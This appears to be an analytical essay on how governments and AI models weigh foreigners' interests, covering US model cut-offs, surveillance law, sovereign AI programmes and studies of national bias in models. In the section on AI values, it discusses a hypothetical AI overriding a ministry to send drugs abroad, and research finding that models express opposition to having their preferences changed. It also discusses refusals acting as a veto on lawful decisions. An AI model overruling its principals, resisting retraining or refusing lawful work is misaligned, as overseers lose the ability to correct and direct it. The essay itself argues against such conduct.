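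OpenAI's contract bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. A 2023 Pentagon directive also requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" of AI in such weapons. OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud, which it says rules out fully autonomous weapons because those would need a model running on the weapon. These safeguards still allow the models to help people choose targets. Foreigners harmed by a mistake can rarely sue in an American court, so the safeguards depend mostly on the military enforcing its own rules.

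Human rights treaties are weaker still, because governments disagree about whom they cover. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States ratified in 1992, prohibits arbitrary interference with privacy. It obliges each state to respect the rights of people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States says a person must meet both conditions. Under this reading, a Kenyan in Nairobi has no claim against it. The UN committee that monitors the treaty says a state must also respect the rights of people under its power or effective control abroad. Even then, a state could argue that intercepting someone's email doesn't amount to control over them.

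The UN human rights chief, quoted by Privacy International, said that indiscriminate mass surveillance is "not permissible under international human rights law". That judgement would cover SOMALGET, but no court can enforce it against the United States. A country can choose to limit its own surveillance of foreigners, as Germany did. In 2020 its constitutional court ruled that the German intelligence service must respect the privacy of foreigners abroad. Parliament rewrote the law to add limits and independent supervision, though Germany still spies on foreigners.

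Europeans have one more protection, which they got by bargaining. EU law restricts sending personal data to countries that don't protect it adequately, and the EU's highest court struck down two transatlantic data agreements, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance. American technology companies needed a replacement, so in October 2022 Joe Biden ordered intelligence agencies to collect foreigners' communications only where necessary and proportionate for listed purposes, and created a court to review complaints from people in approved countries. The EU accepted this as the basis for a new agreement in 2023.

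Biden's order requires agencies to consider everyone's privacy, whatever their nationality, so a Nigerian benefits from it on paper. But a Nigerian can't complain to the review court unless the US government approves Nigeria, and Nigeria has no comparable leverage over American companies. Irion noted that the order was still in force in March 2026 but doubted how much it would protect anyone under the current administration. In January 2025, Trump removed the Democratic members of the board that oversees parts of the arrangement. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2026) says the data agreement rests on "a weakening rule-of-law assumption" and adds that the EU's AI law leaves military AI largely unregulated.

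So European governments have not done all they could for their own citizens either. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Europe's AI Blind Spot* argues that Europeans are more exposed than Americans because their political systems have hardly taken part in the debate about AI in war.

### How much weight did foreigners get?

We can't reliably estimate from these decisions how much weight the government gives to foreigners' welfare. Even a government that cared equally about everyone might have refused access if officials believed that a foreign user might help someone attack American power stations. Cases in which helping foreigners would have added little risk are better evidence.

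The September request is probably the best example. Suppose that letting the British institute test a model alongside American agencies would do Americans 1 unit of expected harm, because more people would have the model before American systems were secure. Suppose it would also spare foreigners 20 units by revealing dangers sooner. A government that refuses then has a *w* below 0.05. Officials with a higher *w* could justify refusing only if they thought the risk to Americans was larger, but the institute had handled unreleased models for years. Officials reversed the refusal within weeks, which suggests they didn't think the risk was very large. Britain may also have complained effectively, and few other countries have as much to offer in return.

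The order on Fable 5 is much weaker evidence of indifference, because foreigners got the model back on the same day as Americans, once the government was satisfied with the safeguards. The administration also wants foreigners to buy American AI, and in July 2025 Trump set up a programme to promote it to allies. That is inconsistent with hostility to foreigners, but a government that cared only about Americans would do the same.

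Surveillance law is clearer, because American officials and lawmakers have written down that a foreigner's privacy abroad gets less protection than an American's. Security can justify only part of the difference. Foreigners' privacy still gets some protection, because agencies need an intelligence purpose and Biden's order remains in force. The laws of war go further by requiring commanders to accept some military disadvantage to spare foreign civilians.

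No rule of that kind covers access to models. When officials suspended Mythos 5, they did not have to consider what a foreign hospital would lose, and their public reasons concerned American security and leadership. Britain could at least ask for an exemption at a summit, but no one there represented a clinic in Malawi.

The next such order could also be worse for foreigners. In June Americans lost access too, so the government had a strong reason to settle the matter quickly. The law firm Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to work out which of their users are foreign nationals and how to block them. Once AI developers can identify and block foreign users, the government will be able to cut them off without American voters noticing.

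## Whom are sovereign AI programmes meant to serve?

Many governments were already paying for their own AI before the United States cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. India approved a programme in March 2024, and South Korea began one in June 2025. If every government directed an AI that served its own people, it would matter less how much the American and Chinese governments cared about foreigners.

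### Why governments pay for their own AI

Governments worry that a foreign supplier will cut them off, as has already happened to some individuals. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, has been under American sanctions since 2025 and can no longer use American digital services, according to the French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). A ministry cut off in the same way would struggle to function. The European Union gets 70% of its cloud computing from suppliers outside its borders, according to Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026).

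Language is another reason. Companies train their models mostly on English and other widely used languages, and have little commercial reason to improve a model's Romansh, which about 60,000 Swiss people speak. A model can also cost more to use in some languages because companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) note in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* that the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others.

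Some governments also want to keep data within their borders. The Swiss canton of Ticino uses Apertus, the publicly funded Swiss model, to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider.

Governments that want jobs for their own engineers pay for domestic AI models even when foreign ones are better. Buying access to an American model or downloading a Chinese one would often be a cheaper way to give citizens good AI, but it would create few of these jobs.

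### What changed after June

The European Commission published its plan for "technological sovereignty" on 3 June, nine days before the American order. It wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. After the order, European politicians demanded more. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that hospitals had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada and Singapore. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said, "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*). Four days after the order, France announced a new AI tool for its civil service (Ranasinghe, 2026, *Anthropic Crackdown By Trump Causes Panic Among US Allies*).

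South Korea made the largest new commitment. Its first project had a budget of about 200 billion won ($136 million), according to The Korea Times (2025). In October 2026 the government announced a separate frontier project with 4.7 trillion won, more than twenty times as much. Of this, 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, and participating companies must match the government's investment (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The June order probably strengthened the case for the new project, but the government also had doubts about the first one. That project aimed for at least 95% of the performance of the leading models, and by September officials were reviewing whether to finish its last round of evaluation (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Both projects are now due to continue,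 though Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, says it is unclear how they will divide the work.

India may ask its defence and aerospace sectors to avoid foreign frontier models (Business Standard, 2026, *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models*). Canada has looked for foreign partners instead. In September it showcased its AI alliance with Germany (Hogg, 2026, *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like*), and in October it agreed to join Europe's shared supercomputer network (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*). Canada will depend less on the United States and more on Europe, which is safer only if Europe is less likely to cut off its access.

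Building data centres at home doesn't solve the problem if they run American models. The French council warns that hosting computing power in France might help in negotiations with Washington but would not stop Washington from cutting off an American service. The company providing the service would still have to obey the American government.

### What seven programmes promise

The documents that set up these programmes mostly promise benefits to the citizens who pay for them.

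| Programme | Public support | Intended beneficiaries | Licence for models | Role of people abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Sovereign AI fund (2026) | £500 million | British founders, workers and the economy | Companies choose | Recruits, rivals and customers |
| IndiaAI Mission (2024) | 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) | Indian start-ups, researchers and citizens | Varies | An audience for India's example |
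| South Korea's first project (2025) | About 200 billion won | Korean industry and citizens | Open, with commercial use allowed | Competitors, and possible users |
| EU sovereignty package (2026) | Seeks €422 billion of investment, with financing undecided | European companies, hospitals and public services | No single licence | Suppliers to rely on less |
| UAE's Falcon models (from 2023) | $300 million pledged to a foundation in 2024 | The Emirati economy and outside developers | Open weights, some with conditions | Users and partners |
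| Canada's computing strategy (2024) | C$2 billion over five years | Canadian researchers and companies | None, as it mainly funds computing power | Not named as beneficiaries |
| Switzerland's Apertus (2025) | Over 10 million chip-hours, plus research funding | Researchers, companies and the public | Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use it commercially | Named as beneficiaries |

The UK government's launch document, *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, is the most openly national. It promises to keep "the economic rewards of AI" in Britain. It mentions foreigners mainly as competitors or as experts Britain would like to hire, with ten free visas for each company that receives investment. Sovereign AI's *Our mission* says the fund will buy stakes of £1 million to £20 million in sectors "where Britain can share in your success". Yet one of the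 first companies to receive support is studying Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, and a treatment would help patients everywhere.

India's cabinet spoke of "Making AI Work for India". PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem* mentions the rest of the world as somewhere India can demonstrate AI's social uses and compete. But India has about 1.46 billion people, more than all of sub-Saharan Africa, so an Indian government that gave foreigners no weight could still do more for poor people than a Swiss government that was generous to foreigners. By August 2026 the Indian government had chosen 20 proposals for Indian models and granted 237 projects about 9.3 million subsidised chip-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That is an average of about 39,000 hours per project, whereas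 a single British start-up can get up to a million.

According to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025), South Korea's ministry liked the chosen teams' openness because that openness would help the Korean AI industry. But an open licence also applies abroad, so a company in Vietnam can use the models too.

We shouldn't infer much about a government's welfare weight, *w*, from these documents alone. Ministers write them for voters, who would object to a jobs programme for Kenyans, and can mention humanity's benefit without committing to anything. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (November 2026), for example, calls for AI "widely available to all" and in the next sentence praises the progress it would bring "for our nations".

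Apertus is more convincing because its developers trained it on more than 1,000 languages, most of which are useful to foreigners but spoken by hardly anyone in Switzerland. *Apertus*, the announcement by EPFL, one of the two universities behind the model, promises AI "for the public good worldwide". The universities also had their own reasons to be open. One of the project's leaders says openness attracts talented researchers.

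Even Switzerland shares its Apertus model more freely than the computing power to run it. Its supercomputing centre is starting a service to run the newer Apertus 1.5, but only for the centre's own users and Swiss academics. People abroad can use an outside project, which had set aside 115,000 chip-hours for Apertus at its launch (Public AI, 2025, *With love, from Switzerland*). That would run about 13 chips for a year.

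### How foreigners gain anyway

A foreigner who runs an open-weight model doesn't have to send its developer any data, but does need suitable hardware. Each parameter usually takes two bytes of memory. The smaller version of Apertus, with 8 billion parameters, therefore needs about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a good graphics card for video games. The larger version, with 70 billion, needs about 140 gigabytes, which requires several such cards or a small server. The best open-weight models are much bigger. Moonshot's Kimi K2 (2025) has a trillion parameters and needs about 500 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte per parameter. A rural clinic can't run a model that large itself, but it can choose between companies that do.

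Other people can also build on an open model. Researchers have built medical models on Apertus, according to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*, and anyone can adapt such a model to local diseases or treatment guidelines. The Swiss team has also published 16 compact models for people with limited hardware. But Apertus's technical lead, Imanol Schlag, said it is "not about competing with frontier models", so it is a poor substitute for someone who needs one to defend a power grid.

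Open models can lower prices even for people who never use them. Suppose a company charges $10 for a task that costs it $2 to run. If other companies can host an open model that does the task almost as well for $3, the first company will have trouble charging $10 for long. Its customers in Peru then benefit from a model that a government funded to create jobs in Seoul.

Sovereign programmes can also leave foreigners worse off. While advanced chips are scarce, the 10,000 that South Korea plans to buy won't be available to others, and a subsidised buyer can outbid a university in Ghana. Richer countries also recruit staff from each other and from poorer countries. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites an estimate that 42% of top AI researchers work abroad, and warns that emigration weakens the countries they leave. Britain's free visas help the researchers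 who get them, but may harm the students they leave behind.

### China's open-weight models

Chinese companies have probably given foreigners more capable AI than all the sovereign programmes in the table combined. DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that let anyone copy, change or sell it. The companies had commercial reasons to give models away. Foreigners who don't trust a Chinese data centre may still use a Chinese model on their own machines, and free models take customers from American rivals. South Korea's frontier project aims to beat the leading Chinese open models.

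These models come with some of Beijing's instructions built in. On subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, DeepSeek's models tend to refuse to answer or repeat the official line. But a foreigner who has the weights can retrain them. Within weeks of the release of DeepSeek's R1, the American company Perplexity published a retrained version that answers questions on these subjects. Foreigners can therefore partly change whom an open-weight model serves, which they can't do with a model in someone else's data centre.

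Beijing has the legal power to restrict exports of AI. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms to its list of controlled technologies, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. In January 2026 its commerce ministry began examining whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, complied with export rules. Neither step stopped companies from publishing model weights, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was openly available that summer. If Beijing did stop them, the models that foreigners already had would fall far behind the frontier within a year or two.

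### Sale, aid and influence

Some governments deliberately export AI. Trump set up the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data centres, models and applications for particular countries. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help, but all packages must comply with export controls. The order's stated aims are to extend American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on technology from America's adversaries.

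This is mostly selling, but a cheap loan can contain some aid. Suppose a country borrows $100 million for a data centre at 3% interest when a commercial lender would charge 8%. It saves $5 million a year in interest. If it repays the loan after ten years, those savings are worth about $34 million today, discounted at 8%. About a third of the loan is a gift, and the country pays for the rest. If the American package costs $34 million more than a rival's, the gift goes to the American companies, much as it does with tied aid.

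China offers more that looks like aid, though on a small scale. In 2024 it sponsored a United Nations resolution on helping developing countries build AI skills, then published an action plan that promised them ten training programmes by the end of 2025. In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which might have its headquarters in Shanghai. Officials from poor countries can learn useful things on a free course, but they may also go home more familiar with Chinese products and more likely to buy them. An organisation in Shanghai would give China influence over international AI rules.

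The Gulf states invest as well as give. In November 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced $1 billion for AI in Africa. One of the bodies in charge is Abu Dhabi's export finance office, which usually lends to foreigners who buy Emirati goods and services. So some of the money may resemble American export loans more than PEPFAR, which gave HIV patients free drugs.

The Emirates also depend on Washington. A deal in May 2025 let them build a huge data centre complex with American chips if they also paid for data centres at least as large in the United States. An African hospital that used the complex could lose access because of a decision in Abu Dhabi or Washington. The United States has been building a wider group of dependent partners through Pax Silica, an alliance to secure chip supplies. Its members include Japan, South Korea, Britain and, since February 2026, India. Nolan describes the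 alliance as an attempt to lock allies into AI infrastructure aligned with the United States.

The same AI package can be a sale, aid and a way to gain influence. For foreigners, that matters less than what they keep if the two governments fall out. Model weights and trained engineers stay in the country, but if it borrowed to subscribe to a model hosted in Virginia, it may lose access and still owe the loan.

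### Would every people have its own principal?

Computing power is far too unequally distributed for most countries to direct a capable AI of their own. If the United States and China have about ninety per cent of it, they have roughly 33 times as much per person as the rest of the world, which includes Germany, Japan and the Gulf states. Poor countries are even further behind. Oxford researchers found in 2025 that only about thirty countries had data centres specialised for AI. Irwin and colleagues describe the others as a "Compute South" that has to rent chips from the "Compute North".

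| | Chips in the national programme | People per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Over 10,000 | About 900 |
| India | Over 38,000 | About 38,000 |

India is far better off than most of the Compute South. Okolo and Raji cite a forecast that training a leading model will cost $1 billion by 2027, about what the government of Liberia spends in a year. They count about 13 African countries with AI strategies or draft policies, but a country with a strategy may still lack the chips to carry it out. Only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet, so even a free chatbot would not reach most of them directly.

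The countries that can afford a programme still rely on foreign hardware. Digital India, a government site, notes that advanced AI chips come mainly from one country. The Swiss supercomputer and South Korea's new project both use Nvidia chips. Relying on foreign chips is less dangerous than relying on a foreign model, because a country that can't buy new chips can keep using its old ones for years, whereas Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in an evening.

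A national AI also serves a people only as well as their government does. A Rohingya family in Myanmar would probably be safer if the army had no AI. Nearly nine in ten residents of the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, and millions of people worldwide are stateless. If each government's AI served only its own citizens, no AI would serve stateless people, and a migrant worker in Dubai would have to hope for help from a government thousands of kilometres away.

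Countries could make each other worse off even if each had an equally good AI and a government that served its citizens well. Suppose each of 100 governments can use its AI to catch more fish in shared seas, which gives its own citizens 2 units of wellbeing but takes 0.1 from each of the other 99 countries. A government with a *w* of zero will do this. If all 100 do, each country gains 2 units and loses 9.9. A government would hold back on its own only if its *w* were above about 0.2. Better AI would make this worse if it helped the fleets find more fish, though it might also help governments negotiate a limit.

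Sovereign AI can still protect a country against pressure. If access to an American model is worth 100 units to a country whose own model is worth 70, losing the American one leaves it only 30 units worse off. Washington can then demand much less in return for access. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can keep some independence. Middle powers may not need to match the two leaders. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor quoted by Nolan, doubts that closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify a race. She may be right about translation or tutoring, but in cybersecurity a slightly better model can find a flaw that the defender's model missed.

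A country with no programme can get some of the same protection from open-weight models. If Malawi can use a Chinese or Swiss model that is worth 60 units to it, it loses 40 units instead of 100 when an American company cuts it off. Malawi would not have to train a model, but it would need someone to keep publishing good ones and a data centre operator willing to run them.

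## Would the AI's own values change how it treats foreigners?

A government can't write an instruction for every case its AI will face. In the cases it leaves open, the AI's behaviour depends on its training. Developers train most models to follow instructions, to refuse some of them and to take some account of people other than the user. Such a model might treat foreigners better or worse than the government using it would.

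### A scarce drug

Suppose a health ministry has 12,000 courses of a drug against a new infection. At home, 10,000 people have a mild form, and each course prevents 0.01 deaths on average. Abroad, 90,000 people have a severe form, and each course prevents 0.2 deaths. So 10,000 courses would save 100 lives at home or 2,000 abroad. A ministry that wanted to do the most good by its own standards would send them abroad if its *w* was above 0.05.

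The ministry could give the job to an AI that only does what the ministry wants, or to one whose developer trained it to care about everyone equally but also to accept that the ministry decides.

| The ministry's instruction | AI that only carries out wishes | AI that also cares about foreigners |
|---|---|---|
| "Treat our citizens first" | Gives citizens 10,000 courses and stores 2,000 | Gives citizens 10,000 courses and suggests sending 2,000 abroad, which would save 400 lives |
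| "Save as many lives as possible" | Assumes that the ministry means citizens, or asks | Asks, and points out that sending everything abroad would save 2,400 lives |
| "Send nothing abroad, even if it expires" | Stores 2,000 courses | Objects, then either obeys or declines to continue |

An AI could also send the drug abroad against orders. That would save lives in this example, but an AI willing to overrule a ministry would also overrule it when the AI was wrong about the disease.

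If the AI accepts the ministry's authority, its concern for foreigners matters most where the ministry has not made a decision. The ministry can also make that concern useless without retraining the AI. If the ministry gives it only the records of domestic patients, the AI may never learn that anyone abroad is ill.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It distinguishes Claude's principals from other people whose interests Claude should still take into account. When Claude negotiates for someone, for instance, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side but not represent their interests. The distinction doesn't depend on nationality, so an AI with these values would give some weight to the foreign patients' interests.

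Governments have no special place among Claude's principals, which are Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and users. Claude should treat instructions from a ministry that buys access like any other customer's, following them roughly as an employee follows a reasonable employer's and giving them less benefit of the doubt the more harm they could do. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, and to judge legitimacy partly by whether elections, courts and a free press can hold the powerful to account. A government can pass that test and still treat foreigners badly, since they don't vote in its elections.

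OpenAI gives its models a narrower role. The company writes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that benefiting humanity is its own goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". The models should follow a chain of command from OpenAI through developers to users. But the *Model Spec* (2025) also aims to prevent serious harm to "users or others", and its ban on using the models for mass surveillance isn't limited to domestic surveillance. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon bans deliberate surveillance of Americans only, so the company's published principles protect foreigners more than the contract does.

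Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how models weigh people of different nationalities.

### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed models pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people from two countries, and made them pick one. From many such choices they estimated how strongly a model preferred each outcome. They then fitted a curve for each country:

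*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

Here *U* is the estimated value of saving *N* people, and *a* and *b* are numbers fitted separately for each country. An *exchange rate* is the number of people from one country who must be saved to equal the value of saving one person from another. If *a* is 1 for both countries and *b* is 2.3 higher for Japan than for the United States, saving one Japanese person has the same value as saving ten Americans.

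That is roughly what they found for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Its choices also ranked American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. If these preferences are taken literally, an American government that adopted them would give a Japanese person a *w* of about 10. But the curve is a strange way to value lives, because it makes saving ten people instead of one as big an improvement as saving 1,000 instead of 100.

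The result also depends on how researchers ask the question. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o compared 11 countries using a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. The model chose that option in every comparison. When the researchers removed it, a ranking of countries reappeared.

Some real choices are forced, such as when a doctor has two patients and one course of a drug. But a doctor with no preference between nationalities could treat whoever is sicker or toss a coin, and the forced question offered neither option. The ranking might therefore come from weak associations that would have no effect if the model had any better reason to choose.

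Reasoning seems to reduce the differences. *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, a forum discussion of a rerun on newer models, quotes Mazeika as saying that the exchange rates come much closer to 1 when models reason before answering. An AI that allocates medicine would presumably reason first.

The task a model is working on also affects these choices. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, make such choices while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another shifted by a median factor of 2.47 between tasks. A model that treated a foreigner and a citizen equally in one task might count the foreigner 2.5 times as much as the citizen in another, or only 0.4 times as much. A government that tested its AI with a questionnaire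 would learn little about how the AI would weigh foreigners when drafting a budget.

There is also a gap between what models choose in a questionnaire and what they do. In one set of preferences reported in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), saving 60 people from Kenya ranked highest among the outcomes for different countries. The study then tested whether models did better work when an outcome they ranked highly was at stake, and found no clear sign of this in 8,400 blind comparisons.

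The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* applies the forced-choice method to newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, but its questions about countries instead ask which country's growing influence the model would welcome and which country it trusts more to be a force for good. A model could prefer Norway to Russia on both questions without valuing a Norwegian's life more than a Russian's.

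### Do models favour their developer's country?

Foreign-policy advice is a more realistic test, since ministries may well ask for it. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), a project of the Washington think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, tests models on more than 66,000 questions, produced by swapping the countries in 400 scenarios. In one scenario, the model must advise a country that resents a border treaty either to accept it or to send troops into the disputed area.

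All seven models showed some bias between countries, often recommending less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. The American models showed this pattern as well as the Chinese one, so the bias was not simply in favor of their developers' governments. More escalation by the United States could be disastrous for foreigners. But the intervention scenarios include disaster relief as well as overthrowing governments, so more intervention would sometimes help foreigners. The models are also old, with GPT-4o among the most capable.

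A much newer test found little favouritism towards home countries. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 American and 12 Chinese models for help in gaining power or taking it from someone else, and varied the nationalities involved. The models were slightly more willing to help others take power from the United States than to help Americans take power from others. They favoured Americans when the power could be gained without anyone losing it. The developer's country made no detectable difference to either pattern.

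When the American side was set against the Chinese side, refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points. The number of people who would lose power mattered far more. Models refused 14% of requests to take power from an individual and 41% of requests to take it from a society. That gives foreign societies some protection, but the models still complied more often than they refused.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, found more evidence of national loyalty when they compared models before and after *post-training*, the stage in which a developer turns a model that has learned to predict text into an assistant. They asked the models which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a dispute. In six of seven small models, post-training moved the answers in the direction associated with the developer's country or region. Western models became less favourable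 to China, and three of the four Chinese models became more favourable.

Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed most, from close to neutral before post-training to favouring China by odds of about 18 to 1 afterwards. None of the other Chinese models ended up clearly favouring China, and a result of six out of seven could easily happen by chance. Still, the Qwen result shows how much a developer can change which country a model favours without changing the text it first learned from.

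A model can also be biased about a government without being biased about that government's people. *Geopolitical alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) found that models judged the same policy differently depending on which state endorsed it. A foreign ministry could avoid this by removing the state's name before asking a model to assess the policy. Removing every clue to a patient's nationality from a medical record would be harder.

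### What governments require

In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". His order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, treats diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of an ideology to keep out. Developers may not deliberately build ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. A developer that loses its contract for breaking these terms may have to pay for removing the model.

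The order doesn't specify how models should weigh foreigners' interests. An official could call equal concern for foreigners an ideological judgment, and a developer could reply that it had published that judgment for every user. The budget office made this reply easier in its December 2025 guidance, which asks agencies to obtain documents about a model and its acceptable uses but doesn't give them a list of correct answers. The order also allows exceptions for national security systems, the ones the government is most likely to use against foreigners.

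China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and not to threaten state power or national unity. They also require developers to prevent discrimination on several grounds, including nationality. This gives foreigners a written protection that the American order doesn't. But the rules cover services for the public in mainland China, so they don't bind an AI that only the army or a ministry uses.

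Even a government with these powers may find an AI's general values harder to control than its answers on subjects such as Tiananmen. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found that ten Chinese models answered surveys about morality and values more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese made little difference. The models probably learned these answers from text that developers everywhere use, and the Chinese government may not have cared enough to change them.

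### Models built for governments

The public documents don't cover every model. Askell and colleagues wrote the constitution for Anthropic's general-access models and note that some specialised models don't fully fit it. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, models for American national security agencies, and said they refused less often when working with classified material. Anthropic's usage rules also let it make exceptions for selected agencies, such as allowing them to analyse foreign intelligence where the law allows. OpenAI has also offered custom models for national security.

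Fewer refusals don't necessarily mean less concern for foreigners. For example, an analyst studying a planned massacre needs a model that will read violent messages. But outsiders can't test these models, so they can't tell whether the developer removed only the refusals that prevented this kind of work.

An expert comment published by the University of Oxford (2026) argues that building universal protections into an AI would protect human rights better than negotiating them in contracts, because outsiders can hardly monitor a state's national security activities. But a government can ask for a different model. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, points out that Anthropic's constitution played no part in the company's dispute with the Pentagon, since Anthropic acknowledged that the document doesn't govern military deployments.

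### If the state controlled the training

A government that trained the AI itself could change its values without asking anyone else to do it. Mazeika and colleagues showed how easy it can be to replace a model's preferences. They simulated an assembly of citizens with profiles drawn from US census data, then trained a small open-weight model to match the assembly's choices. The model's agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. They wanted to make the model's values more balanced, but the assembly didn't represent people in other countries, such as Bangladesh. A government could use the same method with an assembly of its own officials.

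Larger models' values might be harder to change. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar preferences, and that their answers showed more opposition to having those preferences changed. The study did not find that the models actually resisted retraining. Developers are trying to prevent such resistance. Anthropic, for example, wants Claude to be free to refuse work it considers wrong, but never to undermine legitimate human control over its training.

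That is a sensible rule while nobody can be sure a model's values are good. It also means a model with Anthropic's values should not sabotage a lawful government that took over Anthropic and wanted to train those values away. Claude might object, but the government could train away the objection too.

The government might have a practical reason not to train its AI to disregard foreigners. Askell and colleagues believe that training a model in even a narrow behaviour often changes its character more broadly. A model trained to ignore the suffering of foreigners might become callous towards immigrants who are now citizens, or towards citizens in general. A ministry that wanted a kind AI for its hospitals could find it easier to leave the AI's kindness towards foreigners intact and restrict what it was allowed to do.

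A model would probably keep its concern for foreigners if the government controlling it had never thought about that concern, and the model's suggestions might then save many people with little burden on citizens. But the concern would be unlikely to survive a deliberate effort to remove it.

### Should developers choose a state's priorities?

Some people would think the government should win that contest, because voters can remove a health minister but not the staff of an AI company. If citizens have paid for a drug and their government has decided to treat them first, a company in San Francisco has no obvious authority to change that order. Lawfare makes a related criticism of Anthropic's constitution, arguing that the name borrows the authority of public law for a corporate product and that publishing the document doesn't make it legitimate.

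This is a strong argument against an AI that secretly favours foreigners, and an equally strong one against an AI that secretly favours citizens when the ministry has asked for equal treatment. It is much weaker against an AI that openly points out that 2,000 spare courses could save 400 people, because the minister can ignore the suggestion and unelected civil servants give this kind of advice all the time.

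Refusals are harder to judge. A doctor who won't help with torture isn't usurping the government's authority, and the government can look for another doctor. But if only a few companies make frontier models and all their models refuse the same task, the refusals could amount to a veto. That may be welcome if the government wants help with a massacre, but much less so if it is carrying out a lawful, unpopular decision about medicine.

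Foreigners may also doubt that an election settles the matter, because they had no vote in it, though they had no vote at Anthropic or OpenAI either. A company with customers in many countries has some reason to listen to foreigners, but the 90,000 patients in the example may not be able to afford a subscription.

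## What does a government owe foreigners from the benefits of AI?

A government's budgets and rules are evidence of how much weight it gives to foreigners. Philosophers disagree about whether it should give them more, partly because they disagree about what governments are for.

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a government's AI finds a cure for a disease that hardly exists at home. Abroad, ten million people catch it every year and 100,000 of them die. The drug costs $2 a course to make. The government could keep the cure secret, perhaps to hide how capable its AI is. It could patent the drug and sell it for $50, a price that a fifth of the patients can afford. It could let any manufacturer make the drug without a license fee, and the drug would then reach everyone who lives near a working clinic. Or it could do that and also pay to deliver the drug to the remaining patients,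 at $50 each.

| Choice | Patients treated each year | Deaths prevented | Effect on the government's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | None | None | None |
| Sale at $50 | 2 million | 20,000 | +$96 million |
| Free licence | 6 million | 60,000 | None |
| Free licence and funded delivery | 10 million | 100,000 | −$200 million |

A government that licensed the drug instead of selling it would give up $2,400 for each additional life saved. Delivering the drug would then cost $5,000 for each further life saved, roughly what PEPFAR seems to have spent per life.

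### The case for putting citizens first

Robert Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, points out that a government must treat foreigners better than its own citizens in some ways, although most people think it should do more for its citizens. It can conscript its citizens and tax them wherever they live, but it can't do this to foreigners living abroad. It may let a factory pollute its own citizens' air, but international law forbids it to let the factory do the same damage across a border. American law at the time limited a nuclear operator's liability to $560 million, but Goodin argues that this limit would not have applied to Canadians' claims if a reactor in Detroit had polluted Canada.

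Goodin rejects the idea that a country is like a club whose members accept burdens in return for benefits while outsiders get neither. He argues that countries don't choose their members that way. They exclude guest workers who have contributed for years. They also keep citizens with severe disabilities who will never contribute as much as they receive, and few people would want to expel those citizens.

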